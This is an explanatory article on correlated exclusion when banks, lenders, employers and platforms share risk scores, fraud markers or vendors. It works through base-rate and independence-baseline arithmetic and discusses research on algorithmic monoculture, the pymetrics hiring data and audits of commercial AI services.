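# Correlated exclusion when many institutions share the same risk-scoring models

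## Risk scores, flags and how institutions share them

Banks, lenders, insurers, phone companies, shops and online platforms try to estimate the risk of accepting a customer or a payment before they do so. Many use a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person or transaction is to be fraudulent, criminal or unprofitable. Few make the whole estimate alone. They consult the same fraud databases, buy scores from the same vendors and obey the same laws, so an error about one honest person can affect decisions at many institutions. Correlated exclusion occurs when different institutions refuse the same person more often than they would if they judged separately.

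This case is a composite with an invented customer. A care worker in Leeds receives £900 from a former flatmate who is settling old bills. The bank's model scores the payment as a likely sign of money muling, which means letting criminals pass stolen money through one's account. The bank closes the account and files a marker, a record that other members of a shared fraud database can see. Three other companies then turn the care worker down without any evidence of their own. A second bank finds the marker a week later and rejects the care worker's application, and a car-finance lender does the same. A phone company, which buys its risk scores from a vendor, then refuses a monthly contract.

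*Locked out*, an investigation by the British consumer organisation Which?, found that an effective bank blacklist can leave people without a bank account, a mortgage or even a mobile contract for up to six years. A bank's decision to list someone can also rest on weak evidence. In 2023 Virgin Money turned down a Mr L's application for an account and filed a marker against him with Cifas, which runs the main shared fraud database in the UK. He complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK's complaints body for financial customers. According to the service's *DRN-4649579*, its investigator thought the bank's evidence insufficient for a marker and asked the bank to remove it and pay him £150.

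### From a score to a decision

A risk score becomes a decision in four steps: inputs, a model, a threshold and an action. Stripe, a payments company, documents all four for Radar, its system for screening payments for online businesses. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the model uses hundreds of risk factors about each payment, together with data from across the network of businesses that use Stripe. Stripe's *Supported attributes* lists the quantities businesses can use in their own rules, which give an idea of what such data look like. They include the number of cards that have appeared with one email or internet address in the past hour or week, and the number of earlier charges on a card that were blocked or declined. A past refusal can therefore count against the next payment.

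The model uses its inputs to compute a score between 0 and 99. A threshold is the score beyond which an institution refuses a transaction, closes an account or reviews a case. Stripe Radar's default thresholds are 65 for "elevated" risk and 75 for "high" risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments and lets elevated-risk ones through, though some businesses can send these to a human reviewer first. A business can also require extra authentication, in which the customer's bank may ask for proof of identity. A flag is any adverse signal about a person, such as a score past the threshold, a database record or a match with a watchlist (a list of names or faces that institutions use to screen customers).

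The business, as well as the vendor, influences the threshold for blocking payments. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a choice between maximising protection, balancing risk and revenue, and maximising revenue, with estimates of how much fraud each setting would probably stop and how many payments it would let through. Stripe is phasing out the rule that blocks payments based on a single risk score in favour of these settings, which use separate models and adjust thresholds automatically. Another control temporarily blocks more payments when Stripe detects an attack on the business. An honest customer's card may therefore work one day and fail the next, even though nothing about the customer has changed.

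*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes a large consumer bank that rejects online account applicants who are flagged and gives the others an account and a credit card.

### One million applicants

Suppose one million people apply for accounts at a bank and 1% of them are fraudsters. The bank's system flags 90% of the fraudsters and 2% of the honest people. An honest person whom the system flags is a false positive.

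| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest applicants | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 28,800 people with a flag, 19,800 are honest, which is 69%. The same figure follows from the rates alone:

(0.99 × 0.02) / (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.0198 / 0.0288 ≈ 0.69

Most flags fall on honest applicants, even though the system clears 98% of them, because there are 99 honest applicants for every fraudster, and 2% of the honest applicants outnumber 90% of the fraudsters. For most flags to be correct, the system would have to flag less than about 0.91% of honest applicants while still catching 90% of the fraudsters.

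A flag raises the chance that a given applicant is a fraudster from 1% to 31%. That seems a good reason for the bank to look more closely, but a much weaker reason for a second institution to refuse the applicant without checking.

If anything, these round numbers overstate how well the system would perform. In the data that Jesus and colleagues used, between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications were fraudulent, depending on the month. They set the threshold so that 5% of honest applicants were flagged, a limit that clients in the industry typically impose, and their best result on the bank's original data caught 75.4% of the fraud. With those rates and 1% fraud, the million applicants would yield 7,540 correct flags and 49,500 false positives, so 87% of the people flagged would be honest. Some kinds of fraud are rarer still. *Quantum Machine Learning for Few-Shot Impersonation Detection in Digital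 Account Opening* (2026) reports 8 confirmed impersonations among 3,419 account openings, or 0.23%, in 18 months of records from Banco de Créditos e Inversiones, a Chilean bank. At that rate, 91% of the flags from the system in the round-number example would be wrong, although eight cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Raising the threshold cuts the number of false positives and lets more fraud through. In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026), which deals with payments, the threshold follows from a "false-positive budget" of 0.15%, and the system recalculates it as traffic changes. The final model flagged 1,141 fraudulent transactions and only 190 honest ones, so 14% of its flags were wrong. It also missed 2,923 frauds, or 72% of the total. (Fraud made up about 3.4% of these transactions, which by itself makes flags more reliable than they would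 be among account applicants.)

Institutions have their own reasons to keep false positives down. The same paper's cost calculation assumes that losing an honest customer's future business outweighs the loss from a single fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar reason for the usual 5% limit, which is that wrongly flagged customers may move to another bank. Neither accounts for the customer's losses elsewhere, which may include a mortgage and a phone contract if the bank files a marker.

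A bank also can't easily count its mistakes, because when it refuses to open an account, it never finds out whether the applicant would have committed fraud. Pombal and colleagues point out that fraud teams still commonly add such refusals to the training data as confirmed fraud. They simulated this practice on more than 500,000 real applications, retraining the model each month. The false-positive rate stayed at 5% by the bank's own count, but measured against the true labels, the rate among older applicants rose from about 8% to about 30%. In the other study, the best models that Jesus and colleagues trained on their synthetic version of the bank data flagged honest applicants over 50 at more than three times the rate of honest younger applicants.

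### What institutions share

Institutions have good reasons to share what they know. A fraudster refused by one bank will try the next. In the ten-institution test in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, fraud rings made 39 transactions after another bank had already confirmed the ring. Banks caught 19 of these when acting alone and 28 when they had access to the others' findings. Few institutions see enough fraud to build a good model by themselves. Eight confirmed impersonations in 18 months, for example, are very little data to train a model on.

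Institutions can share a record about a person, a vendor's finished score, a component such as training data or a base model, or a rule. Which of these they share affects how an error spreads and how likely the affected person is to get it corrected.

A shared record passes on another institution's conclusion. Examples include Cifas markers, the files of ChexSystems (an American agency that reports on how people have used their deposit accounts), watchlists of names and faces, and lists of banned users that online platforms exchange. More institutions can gain access to a record long after a member files it. For example, Liang (2026), in *Companies House gains access to UK's National Fraud Database*, reports that the UK's company registrar joined the Cifas database in September 2026. If a record is mistaken, the person can at least identify the institution that filed it and ask it to delete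 the record.

When a vendor supplies a finished score, there may be no record to delete, because each client submits the person's details afresh and receives much the same number. Radar works this way in payments, and the identity-verification vendors that serve banks and platforms work similarly. The clearest documentation comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play online games. A score below 0.5 becomes "do not recommend", which usually ends the application before any person has seen it. Forty-two of the vendor's models were each used by more than one company, and an applicant who fails such a model at one company necessarily fails it at any other company that uses it.

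An institution that buys a risk score may formally make the decision itself but add little to the score. This was the issue in a German case about SCHUFA, a credit agency that sells scores to lenders. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the referring court said that an insufficient score led lenders to refuse loans in almost all cases. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision about the person if the lender draws strongly on it.

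Shared components are harder to see, because every institution appears to have its own model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed what researchers now call the component-sharing hypothesis, which *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises as the idea that models built on the same base model or training data will tend to exclude the same individuals. The pymetrics case partly fits this pattern. Twelve of the games were common to all positions, and the vendor reused an applicant's stored results for 330 days, so even its different models assessed a person on the same measurements. Pooled fraud data would presumably spread errors in the same way. If one bank's mistaken refusals entered the pool as confirmed fraud, they would affect every model trained on it.

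Institutions that follow the same rule can exclude the same people without exchanging any data. Jesus and colleagues note that money-laundering regulations may forbid banks to accept certain customers, and every bank under the same regulations has to turn those customers away. Account closures that banks attribute to money-laundering law are another example. Private rules can have a similar effect. Card networks run monitoring programmes for businesses with too much fraud, and Stripe sets its blocking thresholds partly to keep its clients out of them. An appeal to the bank or shop may achieve little in these cases, since the institution did not write the rule.

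In practice these forms of sharing overlap. A vendor can use shared records to calculate its score, and a bank can consult a database because a regulator expects it to. The care worker's second bank and the lender relied on a record, while the phone company relied on a score. But if the score's vendor also uses the fraud database, all three refusals result from the same £900 payment.

### Monoculture and systemic exclusion

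Monoculture, a term borrowed from farming, describes many institutions making decisions with the same model, or with models that share data or a vendor. Its opposite is polyculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) uses the term only for cases where a single algorithm makes all decisions of a certain type. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) also includes decision-makers who rely on similar datasets. This wider sense suits fraud screening better, since banks seldom all run the same system.

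Systemic exclusion is the extreme form of correlated exclusion, in which every institution a person applies to in a market refuses them. Jain and colleagues credit the phrase to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a simulated job market, defines the systemic exclusion rate as the fraction of applicants whom no firm interviews. For bank accounts, the equivalent would be the fraction of applicants whom every bank refuses.

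Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture does not always shut out more people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten candidates end up without a job whether the firms share one algorithm or use ninety, though the choice of system affects which ten. A shared algorithm leaves more people out only if each firm hires everybody above a fixed score. They regard that as a poor model of hiring because it implicitly assumes that polyculture creates extra jobs.

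This objection seems right for hiring. It is much weaker for current accounts, phone contracts and card payments, where the institution has no fixed number of places to fill and accepts nearly everyone on the safe side of a threshold. Two banks that buy the same score and set the same threshold will refuse the same 19,800 honest applicants out of the million. If the banks judged separately, many of those people would get an account at one of them. Lending falls in between, since a lender's funds are limited but it can usually make one more small loan.

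## Why shared scoring makes refusals coincide

Suppose five banks screen the same applicants, and each wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones. If the banks' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given honest applicant is 0.02 to the fifth power, or about 3 in a billion. If they all rely on one judgment, the chance is 2%, because anyone refused by one bank is refused by the rest. Real markets lie somewhere in between.

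### The chance that everyone refuses

Let p be the false-positive rate and k the number of institutions a person applies to. With separate decisions, the chance that all of them refuse an honest person is p^k. This is the independence baseline, the rate of refusal by everyone that one would expect if each institution decided separately at its actual refusal rate. Now suppose that with probability r all k institutions rely on one common judgment about a person, and that otherwise each judges alone. Then:

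chance that all k refuse = r·p + (1 − r)·p^k

The quantity r is also the correlation between the refusals of any two institutions. The formula gives r·p + (1 − r)·p² as the chance that both refuse, compared with p² if they decided independently. The difference is r·p·(1 − p), and dividing it by the variance of one institution's refusals, p·(1 − p), gives r.

| Five banks | False-positive rate at each bank | Honest people whom all five refuse, per million |
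|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions (r = 0) | 2% | 0.003 |
| Slight sharing (r = 0.01) | 2% | 200 |
| Partial sharing (r = 0.3) | 2% | 6,000 |
| One shared judgment (r = 1) | 2% | 20,000 |
| One shared judgment, better score (r = 1) | 1% | 10,000 |

Almost all of the exclusion comes from the term r·p, because p^k shrinks quickly as k grows. Applying to more banks therefore hardly helps. At r = 0.3, an honest person who applies to two banks has a 6,280 in a million chance of being refused by both, and applying to fifty lowers the chance of being refused by all of them only to 6,000 in a million.

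In the last row, a vendor offers a score that halves every bank's errors, and all five banks buy it. Each bank can truthfully report that it now turns away fewer honest people, but its own statistics would not reveal that 10,000 honest people per million can't open an account at any of the five. Separate, less accurate decisions would have excluded practically nobody from all five.

At a given rate of mistaken refusal p, sharing a model doesn't change the total number of refusals. Five banks that each refuse 2% of a million honest applicants make 100,000 mistaken refusals either way. If they decide separately, about 96,000 people get at least one refusal, and nearly all of them get an account at another bank. If they share one judgment, all five banks refuse the same 20,000 people.

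*Picking on the Same Person* measures this bunching by dividing the observed rate at which people are refused by every institution by the independence baseline. A ratio of 1 means that refusals coincide no more than chance would produce. The ratio helps compare markets with different error rates, but it can mislead when read alone. In the table, moving from the worse shared score to the better one halves the number of people shut out but makes the ratio 16 times larger, because the baseline falls faster than the exclusion rate.

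### Fraudsters who try again

The same arithmetic applies to fraudsters. If each of the five banks catches 90% of them and judges independently, only 59% are caught by all five, so 41% get into at least one bank. If the banks share one judgment, 10% get in. Of the 10,000 fraudsters among the million applicants, 4,095 get in when the banks judge independently, 3,167 when r = 0.3, and 1,000 when they share one judgment.

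Moving from separate decisions to one shared judgment keeps out 3,095 more fraudsters and shuts 19,800 honest people out of all five banks, or about 6.4 honest people for each additional fraudster kept out. This ratio is the same for any value of r, because both numbers rise in proportion to it. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much a successful fraudster costs and how badly a person fares without any account, both of which differ a lot between a current account and, say, a shop's loyalty scheme.

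Shaffer's *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, a 1997 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, builds on earlier theoretical work showing that rejected loan applicants can apply to other banks. Because the banks' screening is imperfectly correlated, each additional bank gives a poor risk another chance of passing for a good one. The bank that wins the customer may well be the one that misjudged the risk, which is the "curse" of the title. According to the paper's abstract, common filters such as commercially available credit-scoring models can reduce the problem. This gives banks a sound commercial reason to want correlated decisions, besides avoiding the cost of building their own models.

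Sharing a score also makes a second refusal weaker evidence of fraud. In the example of the million applicants, 31% of flagged applicants are fraudsters. If a second bank judges separately and flags the same person, the probability of fraud rises to 95%, because two separate tests rarely go wrong about the same honest applicant. If the second bank uses the same score, the probability stays at 31%. With r = 0.3, it is 57%. A third institution that treats the two refusals as confirmation may overestimate the probability of fraud, because both could come from the same mistake.

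### Why no two institutions judge quite separately

Different institutions' decisions about the same applicant are never fully independent. Every bank sees the same address, payment history and documents, and most look for the same warning signs. Hedden and Raghavan call the assumption of independent errors implausible for both human judges and algorithms. Hiring managers at different firms tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Algorithms tend to rely on overlapping training data and similar information about each candidate.

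Buying from different vendors does not guarantee independent judgments. The clearest evidence concerns large language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, though the training data may have included the answers to some of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

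The same study simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. With a refusal rate of 75% per firm, the formula gives r ≈ 0.26, so the 0.3 in the table is plausible. It probably overstates shared mistakes, since some of the applicants must have been a poor fit for the job and careful recruiters working separately would also have rejected them. Fraud models also learn from transaction and application records rather than internet text, so their refusals may well coincide either more or less often than those of language models. For deployed scoring systems, the hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues found that more applicants were rejected from every position than the independence baseline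 predicts.

Refusals can coincide even without shared scoring, because some honest people look riskier than others to every bank. In the simulation by Pombal and colleagues, the false-positive rate among older applicants reached about 30%. If five banks all had that rate and decided separately, they would all refuse about 2,430 of every million honest older applicants. The baseline calculated from the 2% average is only 3 in a billion.

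The pattern of sharing matters as well as its average level. Suppose four of the five banks buy the same score and the fifth judges separately. All five then refuse 400 honest people per million, compared with 20,000 if the fifth had bought the score too. If only three share a score and the other two judge separately, the figure is 8. The formula with a single r misses this effect. When four banks share a score, six of the ten pairs of banks agree completely, so the average correlation is 0.6 and the formula predicts 12,000 instead of 400. One bank that judges separately can therefore greatly improve the chances of an honest person who has been refused elsewhere, so long as the person finds that bank and it doesn't consult the same fraud database.

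### Accuracy and arbitrariness

The theoretical literature on monoculture began with the concern that it can harm the institutions themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The evaluators make independent errors, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the evaluators that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though the firms would hire better people on average if both kept their own evaluators.

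The argument goes as follows.

1. If the algorithm is only as accurate as an evaluator, the firm that hires second prefers its own evaluator. A fresh look at the remaining candidates is better, on average, than the second name on a list whose first name has gone. This is one of the two conditions.
2. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the same firm prefers the algorithm. Somewhere in between there is a level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the two.
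3. At that level, both firms do exactly as well with the algorithm as one of them would do by using its own evaluator against a rival with the algorithm.
4. But a firm does better still with its own evaluator against a rival that also uses its own, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. This is the other condition.

Both firms therefore end up worse off than before the algorithm existed. If the algorithm is made very slightly better, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, and both are still worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

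The theorem depends on firms competing for a person whom only one of them can have, so it does not apply directly to bank accounts, since two banks can both open an account for the same customer. But what is good for each institution can still differ from what is good overall. In the example of the better shared score, every bank gains from adopting it, and the harm falls on the honest people whom all of them now refuse. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat the exclusion of particular applicants as a separate concern from the loss of quality, and warn against assuming that gains in accuracy necessarily make up for that exclusion.

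In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) begin by arguing that a single arbitrary refusal generally does not wrong the person refused. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and settle on a decision that serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A lender that uses a poor model loses money, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently. A refusal can still be wrong if, for example, the lender breaks a promise about its criteria or decides based on race, but then something other than the arbitrariness makes it wrong.

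Creel and Hellman's view changes when the same refusal repeats across a market. In one of their examples, the few people in a training set who attended Williams College all happened to default on their loans. A model that learns this pattern will reject Williams graduates for no good reason. If one lender uses it, the graduates can go elsewhere. If most lenders use it, or use different models that learned from the same data, the graduates lose access to credit. Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion on this scale requires a justification, and that an arbitrary criterion can't provide one. Even a criterion that predicts default may not be a sufficient justification, since it shows only that the exclusion is profitable. The algorithm may also pass the standard tests of fairness between groups while repeatedly misjudging the same individuals.

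Creel and Hellman also point out that several models can be equally accurate yet wrong about different people, so a whole market need not share one model's mistakes. This is the basis for their proposed remedy, choosing at random among good models. They cite an estimate that the highest and lowest scores from the three credit bureaus were at least 50 points apart for 29% of American consumers, as a sign that choosing any one bureau would be arbitrary. The estimate also means that, in that market at least, a person with a bad score from one bureau may have had a better one from another.

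The moral argument is the weakest part of the case. Creel and Hellman list theories of freedom, capability and equality that would probably condemn exclusion from a broad range of opportunities, but say that a proper argument would need its own article or book. They judge how serious a case is by how much of the market shuts the person out and how important the good is. Bank accounts are very important, because it is difficult to receive wages or pay rent without one. Losing access to one gaming platform would be much less serious.

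### Places and thresholds

The arithmetic so far assumes that p is the same whether or not institutions share a score. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, show what happens when it differs. In their model, many firms compete for a large pool of applicants, and there are fewer places than applicants. Firms estimate each applicant's true value with some error. Under monoculture every firm sees the same estimate, and under polyculture each firm gets its own. Firms make offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, applicants take the offer they like best, and the cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills the places.

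Under monoculture, an applicant gets a place if the single shared estimate is above the cutoff. Under polyculture, only one of the applicant's separate estimates has to be above it, so the cutoff must be higher to avoid too many offers. For example, suppose two firms together have places for half of the applicants, all the applicants are equally good, and their scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. With a shared score, the cutoff is 0.5. With separate scores, a cutoff of 0.5 would bring offers to 75% of applicants, so it has to rise to about 0.71, which leaves half of them without an offer, the same number as with a shared score.

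Shared scoring changes who gets in. Peng and Garg prove that when many firms make separate estimates (polyculture), nearly all the places go to the best applicants, even though each firm's estimate may be poor, as long as large errors are rare. When large errors are common, Hedden and Raghavan note, polyculture turns into something like a lottery. Under monoculture, where firms share one estimate, good applicants with an unlucky estimate stay out no matter how many firms there are or how many applications they send. But everyone who gets in gets their first choice, because an offer from one firm means an offer from all.

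Hedden and Raghavan build their defence of monoculture on this result and extend it. They argue that a refusal by one firm does not imply refusal by all, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the best candidate left when the second one hires. Polyculture is not necessarily safer for a minority, even though one algorithm is more likely to be biased against it than ninety are. A person can end up jobless even if every algorithm ranks them second, because each firm may have a different favourite. Without any information about the algorithms, a given group is as likely to miss out under one system as under the other. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture must exclude the same people year after year, since a decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance. They add that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect, because every outcome depends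 on one ranking.

Critics of monoculture sometimes stress that a shared algorithm denies the same people any consideration by a human recruiter. Hedden and Raghavan give this little weight because, in their view, passing the first screen does little good for someone who doesn't get the job.

This argument is strong for hiring, because the number of jobs stays fixed. Access to a current account instead depends on a fixed threshold, a case that Hedden and Raghavan set aside. A bank has no fixed number of accounts to give out, so an honest applicant who passes the check takes nothing from the next one. Passing the screen also more or less means getting the account, so no later stage could make passing worthless. Identity checks are an even clearer case, because a vendor can confirm any number of genuine passports in a day. Online platforms generally want as many honest users as they can get.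 But a landlord with one flat to let is in much the same position as an employer.

Thresholds might still move if banks stopped sharing scores. Refused fraudsters would reapply, each bank would see a worse pool of applicants, and it might respond by refusing more people. This is the strongest reason to apply the fixed-places argument to accounts, and the formula gives an idea of how much stricter banks would have to be. For five fully independent banks to shut out as many honest people as one shared judgment does at 2%, each would have to refuse 46% of honest applicants. At r = 0.3, each would have to refuse 6.7%. Banks typically tolerate 5% at most, so 46% is implausible, but 6.7% is close enough to suggest that stricter thresholds could cancel much of the benefit if banks became only somewhat more independent.

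Lending is harder to classify. Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture should not exclude more people from credit because, to a first approximation, creditors have a certain amount to lend and borrowers can only take on so much debt. This seems to hold only if lenders run out of money before they run out of acceptable applicants. A lender with a fixed budget that refuses the care worker in Leeds will lend to someone else, so the total number of borrowers need not change. A car-finance company that can raise more funds whenever it finds a good customer makes one fewer loan when it refuses someone. Even with fixed budgets, a shared fraud marker would rank the same people last at every lender, and algorithms' ability to respond to new information does little to help them if the marker stays on file for years.

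Hedden and Raghavan do discuss goods without a fixed number of places, such as film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They accept that strict monoculture would exclude more people there, but expect competition to soften it, because a ceremony that always copied the others would lose its audience. Similarly, they note that firms can profit by finding good candidates whom everyone else has overlooked.

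Suppose a bank screens the 28,800 applicants flagged by a shared score, 19,800 of whom are honest, with a test that is just as good as the shared score and independent of it. The bank would accept 19,404 honest people and 900 fraudsters. Fraudsters would make up 4.4% of its new customers, about 43 times the rate among people the other banks accepted (0.1%). The bank would still make money if each fraudster cost it less than about 22 honest customers brought in, but customers with small balances and basic accounts may not bring in much.

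## Studies that measure whether the same people are refused everywhere

Real markets lie somewhere between separate decisions and one shared judgment. To measure where, researchers need the decisions that several institutions made about the same people, and these data are hard to get. A bank knows whom it has refused, but usually not whether those people found an account elsewhere. Most existing measurements come from hiring and commercial AI services.

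### Counting refusals by everyone

Researchers start with a table with a row for each person and a column for each decision-maker. A cell contains 1 if that decision-maker refused that person and 0 if not. The share of rows containing only 1s is the observed rate of refusal by every decision-maker. The independence baseline depends only on the column averages, which are the decision-makers' refusal rates.

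Suppose firm A refuses 40% of applicants and firm B refuses 50%. If the two decisions are unrelated, 20% of applicants are refused by both firms (0.4 × 0.5), 50% by exactly one, and 30% by neither. Now suppose 32% are refused by both, while each firm's overall refusal rate stays the same. Then 26% must be refused by exactly one firm and 42% by neither. More applicants than expected are refused by both firms or by neither, and fewer by only one.

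With more firms, the baseline is a Poisson-binomial distribution, which is the distribution of the number of heads when several coins, each with its own bias, are tossed once. Each coin stands for a firm, and heads stands for a refusal. If people apply to different firms, the researcher uses those firms' refusal rates to calculate each person's chance of being refused by every firm they chose, then averages these chances. Bommasani and colleagues also describe the baseline without a formula, as how often all three applicants fail when a different random applicant is picked at each of three firms.

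### One hiring vendor and 156 employers

The largest study of deployed scoring, by Bommasani and colleagues, covers 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers through the hiring vendor pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role from those of random people in its database. On average, 41.8% of applicants were not recommended, which the researchers treat as a refusal. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential company information from the paper but could not block the findings.

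The obvious case of monoculture, in which the same model scores one person at two companies, was too rare to study. The main analysis therefore covers everyone who applied to more than one position that used any pymetrics model. This excludes the 84% of applicants who applied only once but leaves more than 500,000 people.

Among people who applied to four positions, the vendor's models refused 10% at all four. Among those who applied to ten, they refused 4% at all ten. The table compares these figures with a rough baseline that assumes every position refuses between 42% and 50% of applicants. The study's own baseline uses each position's actual refusal rate, and the observed share of people refused everywhere exceeded it for every number of applications. The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment with invented applicants.

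| Applications | pymetrics: refused by all | pymetrics: rough baseline | Invented applicants: refused by all | Invented applicants: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% to 6% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | under 0.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

The figure for ten applications rests on only 522 people, about 21 of whom got ten refusals. The baseline rate implies at most one such person, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Selection is a more likely one, because people who get a job stop applying, and those who reach a tenth application probably include unusually many whom earlier employers turned down. This would raise the observed rate even if the vendor's models had little in common.

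A simulation in the same study largely avoids this problem. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random, most of whom would have applied only once, and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people for whom results came back, so nobody was refused by every model.

No one would apply to all 495 jobs, some of which are in the wrong country or line of work. The researchers therefore limited each person's options to the models that had also scored other applicants to the same positions, 145 on average. They then drew models at random from this set and found that a person would need 25 for the chance of refusal by all of them to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the independence baseline.

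The unluckiest person in the sample, recommended by 52 of 495 models, would have about a one-in-three chance of being refused by all of ten randomly chosen models, and about a 6% chance of being refused by all of 25. Applying to more places does eventually work, but slowly. In the real applications, each extra application between the fourth and the tenth cut the rate of refusal by everyone by about 14%, whereas independent decisions would have cut it by at least half. With a single shared judgment or a shared fraud marker, by contrast, the rate eventually stops falling, however many applications people make.

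### What the hiring data cannot separate

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues ran the same calculation on data from an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Only some of these companies used screening software, and those that did probably bought it from different vendors. The rate at which applicants were refused everywhere was not statistically distinguishable from the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be a distinctive feature of screening by one central vendor.

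This contrast seems weaker than it first looks. The economists designed the CVs to be about equally attractive to each employer. Bommasani and colleagues then treated two CVs as the same person if they shared a name and a few other traits, such as race, age group and club memberships, even though the addresses differed. Such a "person" has almost no consistent strengths or weaknesses for recruiters to notice. Real applicants have them, so some would be refused everywhere even if every recruiter decided independently. The experiment shows that employers didn't consistently turn down the same names, but it can't show how often separate recruiters would agree about real people.

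Another possible cause of the excess is that pymetrics reused each applicant's stored game results for 330 days. If someone played badly because of illness or a noisy room, every employer they applied to in that period would receive a score based on those results, even if the employers' models were quite different. The study does not separate this effect from similarity between the models. Comparing applications less than 330 days apart with applications further apart could do so.

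Letting people retake the games would help if the stored results cause the repeated refusals, but it would change little if the models all reward the same traits. Shared inputs are at least as common in fraud screening, where a marker can stay on file for six years and several banks may look at the same credit record.

The study also counts recommendations, not jobs. Hedden and Raghavan's objection about fixed numbers of places applies here, because an employer that passes over one applicant normally hires another. The excess shows that the vendor's models repeatedly refused the same people, but not that more people ended up unemployed.

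The vendor's overall averages hid differences between groups. US regulators may look more closely when a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group. No racial group fell below that line across all pymetrics applications. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, the rate for Black applicants was below the line by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions, and these positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. Only about 40% of all applicants reported their race. A bank or vendor that checks only its overall rates could miss the same kind of problem.

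### Agreement and error

The biggest gap in the hiring data is that nobody knows which refused applicants would have done the job well. This matters because employers who correctly refuse unsuitable applicants also refuse the same people.

In the earlier example of a million bank applicants, the system flags 90% of the 10,000 fraudsters and 2% of the honest applicants, or 2.88% of everyone. If two banks have equally good systems whose mistakes are unrelated, the independence baseline predicts that 0.083% of applicants will be refused by both. The actual share is 0.85%, about ten times as many, because 81% of the fraudsters fail both checks. Of the 8,496 people whom both banks refuse, 8,100 are fraudsters and 396 are honest, exactly the number of honest people expected by chance.

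An excess over the baseline can therefore come from correct judgments as well as shared mistakes. Better systems agree more often about the people they judge correctly, so this part of the excess is larger for them. The cleanest solution is to calculate both the observed rate and the baseline only for honest people, but a bank rarely finds out whether the people it refused were honest.

Researchers can avoid this problem when the correct answers are known. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, used an audit of commercial AI services from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. For each of three tasks, the audit tested three companies' systems on the same standard datasets, eleven in all, every year from 2020 to 2022. The researchers counted only wrong answers as failures, so agreement on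 correct answers could not inflate the result. On all eleven datasets, the three systems were wrong together more often than the baseline predicts. Each baseline below is the product of the three systems' error rates.

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong: baseline | All three wrong: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
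| Recognising emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Judging whether a text is positive (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

In many of the datasets, when the best system failed a user, both competitors also failed that user about half the time.

Toups and colleagues also looked at who benefits when one company improves its system. From 2020 to 2021, Amazon's error rate on the WAIMAI texts fell by 2.5 percentage points. Both competitors already handled almost two-thirds of the texts it newly got right. Amazon's system also corrected its results on 78 texts that all three systems had got wrong, but it began to fail on 78 others that both competitors got wrong, so the number of texts that all three got wrong did not change. Across all the improvements in the audit, only about 10% of the gain came from cases where both competitors failed, although such cases made up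 27% of the errors that could have been corrected.

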